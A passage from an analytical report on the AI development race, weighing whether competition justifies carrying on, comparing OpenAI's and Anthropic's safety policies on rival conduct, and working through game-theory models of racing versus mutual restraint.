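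The break-even rule above assumes that each year of delay leads to 30 million deaths, so a three-month delay leads to about 7.5 million. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Three more months of research then reduce the risk by about 0.26 percentage points, which saves about 21 million lives in expectation. So A should withdraw, provided B is exactly as careful as A.

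If B is even slightly less careful than A, A's withdrawal can do more harm than good. This would happen if launching on A's original date would have carried a risk of 10.2% for B, instead of 10%. If safety research moves much faster and halves the risk each year, A should still withdraw as long as B's risk on that date is below about 11.8%. A few months' delay is useful, but a modest difference in carefulness can cancel the benefit. The claim that a worse rival would take over is therefore a much better argument against stopping unilaterally than the claim that nothing would change.

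### Would a worse rival take the lead?

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of this in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, is offered a job researching it. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. If only consequences count, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this answer came too easily, because it treats George's convictions as just one more thing to weigh. But Williams did not show that George must refuse, and someone who could save lives by taking the job would need a strong reason to refuse.

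George's case stipulates that the rival is worse, but for AI this has to be shown. A rival could be worse because it is less careful, and so more likely to lose control of its systems, or because it would keep control and use them for bad ends. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, is mostly about the second danger. It warns that AI will soon make it possible to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power among nations, and argues that the United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead.

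That argument applies to countries much better than to companies. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI or Google would probably become the front-runner, and the United States would still lead. To justify carrying on, an American company has to show that the other American companies are less careful.

For a whole country, the political argument can be very strong. Suppose a Chinese lead carried a 5% chance of lasting authoritarian domination, and that this would be half as bad as extinction. That would be as bad as adding 2.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, about ten times the benefit of the three-month delay. The 5% figure is doubtful, since a lead of a few months might not turn into permanent power. The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it builds, and if no country can, it matters little which one wins.

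### Anthropic's case for taking part

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has always claimed that it is worried about AI and that it is right to build it. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. As a middle way, Anthropic aims to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

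It has had some success. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies copied its filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, and note that California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them when writing laws.

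However, these measures are much smaller sacrifices than a delay of several months in such a competitive market. Anthropic also admits that it hoped its capability thresholds would create agreement about when to act, and that this mostly failed. Its models came close to the thresholds, but the test results were too ambiguous to show whether the models had passed them. Competitors can also copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one, and Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to relax their own commitments.

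A more basic objection is that each careful entrant speeds up the race. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that year. Six years later some of its staff left to found Anthropic, a more careful company. There are now three well-funded competitors, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, where there might have been only Google.

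How much safer a newcomer must be to make up for this depends on its chance of launching first and on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If its arrival brings the launch forward from 18 months to 12, and safety research halves the risk each year, the lost six months would have removed 29% of the risk. A newcomer certain to launch first would then have to be at least 29% safer than its rivals. One with a one-in-three chance of being first would have to be 88% safer, because it speeds up the race whether or not it wins. If safety research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, these figures fall to 5% and 15%. All four figures ignore the benefits of having AI sooner. The required advantage also depends heavily on whether the race to the top works, because a newcomer needs a smaller one if its example makes the other companies safer.

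The objection is stronger against entering the race than against staying in it. Leaving now would not undo any acceleration that Anthropic has already caused, and might put a less careful company in front. But a leading company keeps speeding up the others by showing them what is possible and giving them someone to catch.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, criticized this reasoning. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff do understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that no rival would act as responsibly.

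Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reported that those conditions might eventually have to include a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. So Coxon was not proposing that one company should stop on its own.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of the equity would have vested. That is good evidence of sincerity, though it does not show that Coxon is right about the race. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon but also said that Anthropic was trying its best, and stayed there. The two largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether working at a frontier laboratory reduces it.

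After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic can presumably hire someone else to do the same research, perhaps after a delay, but it cannot so easily offset the effect of Coxon's post, which had more than 115 million views within about a day. Martin lists Coxon's warning among the events that pushed the debate about self-improving AI into the mainstream that month. Amodei's essay on pacing appeared the following weekend, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with it within 24 hours. It is hard to tell how much Coxon contributed to that, since the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed all of them. Still, Glover thought people leave out side effects of this kind when they conclude that refusing makes no difference.

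### Does competition excuse carrying on?

Someone with a justification did the right thing, while someone with an excuse did the wrong thing but is not to blame for it. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in response to Coxon that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Fear of those competitors might justify building it, but commercial pressure could at most excuse it.

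The excuse works only if the companies have no acceptable alternative, and they have more options than it implies. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Martin, Altman said safety concerns would also delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. None of these steps amounts to leaving the race, and a company that did leave could lose its investors and most of its staff. Still, people do not normally accept losing a business as an excuse for endangering strangers' lives.

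English law is stricter than that. Duress requires a threat of death or serious injury, and even then it is no defence to murder. People who chose to join a criminal group generally cannot rely on it either, if they should have foreseen that someone might coerce them. AI developers are not criminals, and most are trying to do good, but they joined the race voluntarily, and some had warned about races beforehand.

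People who sincerely believe that they cannot stop alone should want someone to make everyone stop. In early 2026, Williams and Freund argued that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts to do so seemed to lag behind. Amodei's September essay partly met this criticism by calling on governments to require every frontier company to give evaluators the new access.

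### What company safety policies allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both take their rivals' conduct into account in their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level in biology, for instance, could help people with only basic training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI will not release a High-level model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the Critical level, which includes fully automated AI research, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

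The clause about rivals applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. It may do this only if

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
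- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

So a rumour about a rival is not enough, and OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards to the rival's level. The first condition is the weak point, because OpenAI judges for itself what counts as a meaningful increase. Several companies could each decide that their own small addition was not meaningful, as Glover's bandits could about the beans each of them took. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions do not apply to that judgement. The framework is still in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, calls it the foundation of the company's approach.

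Anthropic's policy has changed more. Williams and Freund trace its escape clause to the first version, from 2023, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Otherwise the rules were firm. Under the May 2025 text, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training comparable or more capable models until that security was in place.

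The February 2026 revision removed that general commitment to pause. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July explains that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone.

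Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival has a dangerous model and weak safeguards | May lower its own requirements, under the three conditions | No promise to delay |
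| The company has a clear lead | Usual requirements | Delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival can show strong safety measures | Usual requirements | Delays as needed until it matches or exceeds them |

The top row is the situation people have in mind when they say China will not slow down. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it has not committed to doing so. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it has to explain that reasoning in a risk report. If the reasoning plays a major role, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors.

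According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund were unhappy about this at first but came to think it better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. The change makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest, since the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But careless rivals now have more influence over how careful Anthropic has to be.

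### The same argument on the other side

If the claim that rivals will build it anyway justifies racing in the United States, it also justifies racing in China. A Chinese official could say that China cannot pause because the Americans won't, and quote Bessent as proof. A Chinese developer could point to the Hugging Face break-in and Hubinger's estimate of the risk, and add that OpenAI and Anthropic are both carrying on.

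Two rivals can both be right that holding back alone would change nothing, but only because each expects the other to continue. They are partly creating the inevitability they describe. If each is racing solely because of the other, neither has shown that the technology would arrive on the same date if both stopped.

Two developers may each claim to be more careful than the other, but at most one can be right. That one may have good reason to continue, just as a careful surgeon shouldn't stop operating because careless surgeons also think they are careful. But when every competitor claims to be the responsible one, outsiders should discount all the claims, and so should the competitors themselves. Someone can also reasonably believe that a democratic lead would be better for the world, but this won't persuade the Chinese government, which will have another reason to hurry if the United States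 speeds up. Any estimate of the benefits of leading has to subtract the effect of a faster rival.

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 Joseph Rotblat had learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and he left the project. Almost everyone else stayed. Some had other reasons by then, such as ending the war with Japan, but the original argument had justified building the bomb only while Germany might build one.

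The same holds for AI. Anyone who argues "We must build it because they will" has a reason to continue while the rival continues, but is also committed to slowing down if the rival does or turns out to be far behind. Anthropic accepts part of this in its written policy, where it promises to delay when it has a clear lead.

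## Which game the rivals are playing

Anyone who says "We must build it because they will" assumes that racing is the best reply to a rival who races. It often is, but not always, and racing can be a bad reply to a rival who would hold back. We can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which beliefs about AI make racing rational.

### A model with two rivals

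Two rivals, such as the United States and China, each decide once whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or hold back. Neither knows what the other will choose. A side that builds the system first and safely gets 1, and a catastrophe gives both sides 0. If the rival builds it safely, the loser gets v. If both hold back, each gets m. The chance of catastrophe is q if only one side races and p if both do, and two racers are equally likely to win. One side's expected payoffs are then:

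| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | m | (1 − q)v |
| Race | 1 − q | (1 − p)(1 + v)/2 |

In the bottom right corner, the two sides avoid catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and each then has an even chance of getting 1 or v.

In the cases below, m is 0.8 and v is 0.3. Mutual restraint is therefore nearly as good as winning, and losing is bad but much better than a catastrophe. The values of p and q are only examples, since estimates of the real risk vary widely.

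With a fairly low risk, q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Race | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.52 each, although each would get 0.8 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 0.1 by racing. The rivals need to enforce restraint with a penalty for racing that is larger than 0.1, or larger than 0.2 if they catch cheats only half the time.

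If racing alone is more dangerous, the game changes. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.4:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Now each side wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Both holding back and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. To hold back, each side needs assurance that the other will too. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it is at least 64% sure of that, so moderate suspicion can start a race that neither side wants.

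It is also possible that one racer would be fairly safe but two would be very dangerous, because each would drop its precautions to stay ahead. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.7:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Race | 0.90 | 0.195 |

This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants to race if the other holds back, but to hold back if the other races. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that it cannot stop. Bessent's "We can't pause" would make sense in this game, provided China believed it and did not say the same. If neither side can predict the other's choice, in equilibrium each races 57% of the time, so both race about a third of the time. A binding commitment made in advance would help, either by both sides to hold back or by the one that races to share the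 benefits with the one that holds back.

Finally, with q = 0.3 and p = 0.8:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.13 |

Holding back is best whatever the rival does, so neither side needs a treaty or trust in the other, only an accurate idea of the risk. Grace compares such a situation to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without any agreement because hardly anyone thinks it would be good for them.

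### Which beliefs make racing rational

Against a rival who holds back, racing pays if q is less than 1 − m, which is 20% here. Against a rival who races, it pays if

p < 1 − 2v(1 − q)/(1 + v)

which is 58% when q is 0.1 and 68% when q is 0.3.

People who think nothing else matters if China pulls ahead are in effect setting v close to zero. At v = 0, a side does best to race if its rival races, however high p is, unless catastrophe is certain. This rules out Chicken and the last case. But the first threshold does not depend on v, so a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too if q is above 20%, however terrible losing would be.

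*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash had argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and a country that has held back cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%. The post replies that 50% is the right threshold only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, compared with nobody building a superintelligence. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. In the model above, catastrophe is 0.8 below mutual restraint and winning is 0.2 above it, so doom is four times as bad and the threshold is 20%. Ash is still right that retaliation would come too late, and in a stag hunt, a side that suspects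 a secret project has good reason to start its own.

The value of m depends partly on what the rivals agree to. If they only postpone the same race, each can expect at most 0.65 from restraint, the average of an even chance at 1 or 0.3. The stag hunt above then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone yields more, 0.7. An agreement that also settles how to share the benefits of AI should therefore be easier to keep than one that only delays the race.

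### How rivals give up safety to win

Real developers can also choose how careful to be while racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team whose capability minus s is highest builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. So 1 − e is the same as v in the model above.

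In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting someone else win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε/n in total. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

which is the equilibrium, unless it comes to more than 1, when every team is perfectly safe. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

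Armstrong and colleagues also solved versions in which each team knows its own capability, or everybody's. If μ is 2, so that differences in skill can be twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
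| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and having more teams usually does too. Extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors. Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk here, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

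That is an argument for secrecy only if the teams choose just once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. They found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A team in a one-off race can use knowledge of its rival to judge how much it must risk to win, but in a continuing race it can also use that knowledge to check whether the rival is still going slowly. Any agreement between the United States and China would have to last for some time, so their result is the better guide to it.

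*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Coordinating under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff lengthens the time to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. Gan took the racing figures as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the gap is only an illustration.

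The gap has more general causes. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the damage its speed might do, and going faster improves its chance of winning the prize. Safety audits alone don't remove either incentive, so Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In that voluntary agreement of September 2026, six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, both incentives would disappear, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the whole risk its research added. In practice, publication would also help developers who had not agreed to anything.

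### When the prize may not be worth winning

Grace has long argued that people call AI an arms race without checking whether it has the payoffs of one. In Grace's version of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a side with more weapons than its rival takes the rival's property, worth 10. Building is best whatever the rival does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything both sides own, which makes building the better choice only if the rival builds too. If the rival builds, building yields −6 on average and holding back yields −10. If the rival holds back, building yields −1 on average and holding back yields 0.

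With Grace's payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Grace made these numbers up, as anyone would have to, but they show that a winner-takes-all race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

Going fast can be a mistake even when the risk is much lower. Grace also built two spreadsheet models. In one, each player chooses a speed, while the amount of safety work is fixed. In the other, each player divides its effort between safety and capability, and its safety work partly helps the other player. Grace describes a case in the second model that seems made for racing:

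- AI built without any safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- The opponent puts everything into capability and nothing into safety.
- The opponent's values are slightly worse, so it has a 5% chance of spoiling even a success.
- A player that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, instead of 50%.
- Half of its safety work carries over to the opponent.

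Yet the best choice is to put everything into safety. By a rough calculation, the player's safety work gets the opponent halfway to full safety, which removes about 7 of the 14 percentage points of risk. Letting the opponent win every time, instead of half the time, loses the player only about 2.5 points. The sacrifice stops being worthwhile if less than about a fifth of the safety work carries over to the opponent, so the conclusion may not hold if rivals keep their research secret or ignore each other's.

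*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that when companies and governments race, this is evidence about their behaviour, not about whether racing is in their interests. Several cities might compete to drag the biggest wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, but their hurry would not be evidence that the horses held treasure rather than soldiers. This matters because people cite the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss negotiating with rivals. Both arguments require racing to be in the rivals' interests.

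Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the case for racing from its own premises. A state would need to race for superintelligence only if the first to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and if states understood this. But in that case, they argue, a race brings three dangers:

- A rival with nuclear weapons would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, because it could not defend itself afterwards.
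- Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be ruinous, and the very fast progress needed to produce such an advantage would make control harder.
- The few people in charge of the system would have power over their own country too, so an American victory could end American democracy.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns of war, and says a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

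Katzke and Futerman accept that racing can still be rational. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If America considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should build. But if China would also prefer that nobody built one, an agreement could lower the 20%. If it fell below 10%, holding back would be the better choice, even with some chance of cheating.

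Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has this structure only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) A side should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will, compared with 64% in the stag hunt above. The threshold is lower because mutual restraint is so much better than racing alone in their example. They give good reasons for thinking it is much better, but they do not derive the figure of 10.

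The argument also works best against people who want a decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to bring large but gradual economic and military benefits could push its companies to hurry without accepting either premise. Katzke and Futerman agree that this competition would continue, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They want to stop only projects aimed at superintelligence, which leaves open how to tell such a project from ordinary competition.

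Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If so, a government that assumes its own choice won't affect its rival's will overestimate the benefits of racing.

### How a lead changes the incentives

The model at the start of this section gives the two sides equal chances, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead. Each state either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or "pauses" and takes no risk. A pausing state can still win, but it is slower, so the paper's "pause" is closer to what this report calls pacing. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C if there is a catastrophe.

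In this model, mutual restraint is stable once C is above about 1.6, if the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and small differences in capability largely decide the winner. When C is above about 8.9, each state holds back whatever the other does. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt. Both thresholds fall if losing is less bad or the outcome is harder to predict.

A lead makes mutual restraint harder. With C at 2, evenly matched states can both hold back. But if one of them would win 88% of the time when both chose the same policy, the front-runner holds back and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The front-runner will probably win anyway, so extra speed adds little to its chances, while the laggard has little hope of winning unless it takes risks. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". If this describes the real situation, a large American lead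 gives the United States a reason to slow down and China a reason to hurry, and an agreement would have to offer China something better than second place.

### Does the size of the danger matter?

In all these models, a large enough danger eventually favours restraint. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. The first side to launch AI spends I and gets a prize V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. Otherwise both sides lose D. If the other side gets nothing when the launch succeeds, the payoffs are:

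- Launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

The advantage of launching first is the difference, πV − I. The harm from a catastrophe, D, cancels out because a side suffers it equally whether it or its rival causes the catastrophe. Each side therefore launches whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which both sides rush to launch despite an expected loss. This region grows with D.

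The algebra is correct, but it compares launching only with letting the rival launch at the same risk, and leaves out the possibility that nobody launches. In the model at the start of this section, Tan's comparison is the right-hand column with p equal to q, where racing is always the better choice. Tan says explicitly that the analysis is about a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. It explains well why races are hard to stop, and it gives a good reason to reach an agreement before anyone is ready to launch. But it is not evidence that a side would race against a rival it expected to hold back.

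Tan also shows that sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to rush. If the loser receives a share S of the benefits, the prize must be worth I/((1 − 2S)π) before anyone rushes. That threshold grows without limit as S approaches one half, and at an equal split neither side gains by being first.

### Playing more than once

The rivals do not really choose once and for all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared a single choice with a repeated one. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking at most or all important tasks, gets A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk. A country that does not accelerate while its rival does has a chance x of being first. The single-choice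 game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. With A = 1, B = 0.3 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is a cost of 0.175. Chicken does not arise under realistic assumptions in this model, because two countries accelerating are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list that as a limitation.

In the repeated version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If they earn the same from their existing AI whatever they do, restraint is stable if c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B) times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With c at 0.05, the single-choice game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but repeated play sustains restraint if that chance is below 29%. Repeated play helps because a country that accelerates first gets only one round's head start before the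 other reacts, and AGI will probably not arrive in that round.

A round here is the time it takes to discover cheating, so faster detection makes restraint easier. The calculation also suggests that restraint becomes harder as the goal gets closer. If automated AI research raised the chance of a breakthrough within one round from 5% to 40%, an agreement that had held for years could stop being in either side's interest.

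Fudenberg and Koh's continuous game behaves much like the single-choice one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is intermediate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. The agreement between such different models is encouraging, though they all assume that players calculate well.

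People do not always calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which volunteers played a simplified race lasting at least five rounds. Their unsafe choices were partly explained by a taste for risk, but their own early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. The results suggest that a bad start can be hard to reverse. They cannot show how people treat a shared catastrophe, because each unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it.

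### No finish line, and more than two players

Most of these models assume a finish line, which real AI development may not have. If capabilities improve gradually and the country in second place catches up within months, losing is less serious, so v is higher. Raising v from 0.3 to 0.6 in the model at the start of this section lowers the second threshold from 58% to 33% when q is 0.1, and from 68% to 48% when q is 0.3. Racing against a rival that is also racing is then rational in fewer cases.

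If the race has no finish line, a careful winner does not end the danger, because the loser may still build a dangerous system of its own. That makes winning less valuable and gives both sides more reason to want a common rule. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one from doing harm, and acknowledges that without this assumption, holding back would be best in more cases.

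The models also treat each country as one player with one set of interests. As Grace pointed out in TIME in 2023, whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors. If the head of a company values mutual restraint at 0.5 instead of 0.8, racing alone looks worthwhile at any q below 50%. So the United States could be in a stag hunt with China while American companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. The US government could deal with the companies' dilemma by law, without waiting for China.

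Politicians also have their own incentives. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government facing an election every four years may choose short-term policies that harm the country in the long run. A Chinese negotiator would also have to consider whether the next American president would keep an agreement.

### When the rivals disagree about the risk

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that both sides agree about the danger. Disagreement can cause a race that neither side would run if it knew the truth.

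Two rivals might agree that q is 0.3, while one thinks p is 0.4 and the other thinks, correctly, that it is 0.8. The pessimist will hold back whatever its rival does. If the optimist knew that, it would hold back too, because 0.8 is better than 0.7. But if the optimist assumes that the pessimist shares its view, it may think they are in a stag hunt and race for fear of being left behind, taking a 30% risk of catastrophe even though the pessimist was going to hold back anyway.

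One side's mistake about the risk can also lead a well-informed rival to race. If the true values are q = 0.3 and p = 0.4, two well-informed sides can both hold back and get 0.8. But if one side believes that q is 0.1 and p is 0.2, it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. The other side knows the real risk, but its best reply is to race too, and each gets 0.39. Both sides can have reason to race even when neither is wrong about AI. This happens if the Americans wrongly believe that the Chinese think AI is safe, and the Chinese know that the Americans believe this.

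Disagreement is probably most dangerous when each side thinks it is the careful one. Say that each puts the risk at 10% if it races alone but at 50% if its rival does. If both race, each expects a 20% risk if it wins itself and a 60% risk if the rival wins. The payoffs, as each side sees them, are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Race | 0.90 | 0.46 |

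Both rivals think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But if they are in fact equally careful, and the truth lies halfway between their estimates, then q is 0.3 and p is 0.4, and the game is a stag hunt, in which both could have held back.

In TIME, Grace compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully. Tan uses the term "saviour premium" for the extra incentive a side has to go first when it believes it is safer than its rival. Tan shows that this premium equals D, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of the prize, multiplied by the difference between the two sides' supposed chances of success. If a catastrophe is 50 times as bad as the prize is good, a side that thinks it is just two percentage points safer than its rival gains as much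 from the premium as from the prize. A side that believes it is safer therefore becomes more eager to go first as its fear of catastrophe grows.

Mistakes about a rival's intentions can prolong a race too. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers two firms that risk a shared disaster each time they advance the technology. If both are rational and can see what the other is doing, they go no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to give up. They go further when their information about each other is out of date.

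If each of two rivals thinks it is the careful one, each wants to race even if it trusts the other to hold back. Inspections confirming that both were holding back would therefore not be enough to prevent a race. The two sides would need evidence about the danger itself, from tests whose results both accept. Secret tests could make matters worse if each side became more confident that its own systems were the safe ones.

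## What China is doing and what it says

In the models above, the best choice for the United States depends on what China would do, and many American politicians treat China's response as known. On 15 September 2026, a week after Bessent said the Chinese won't pause, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. He also said AI companies can regulate themselves. Bessent thought laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) reported both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

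"China won't slow down" can mean that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, that Chinese companies would continue if American ones stopped, or that the Chinese government would refuse even a limit that applied equally to both countries. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another. For example, China, like the United States, might refuse to stop alone but still accept a joint limit.

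### What a Chinese lead might mean

Anthropic gave a detailed account of the dangers in *2028*, its policy paper of May 2026.

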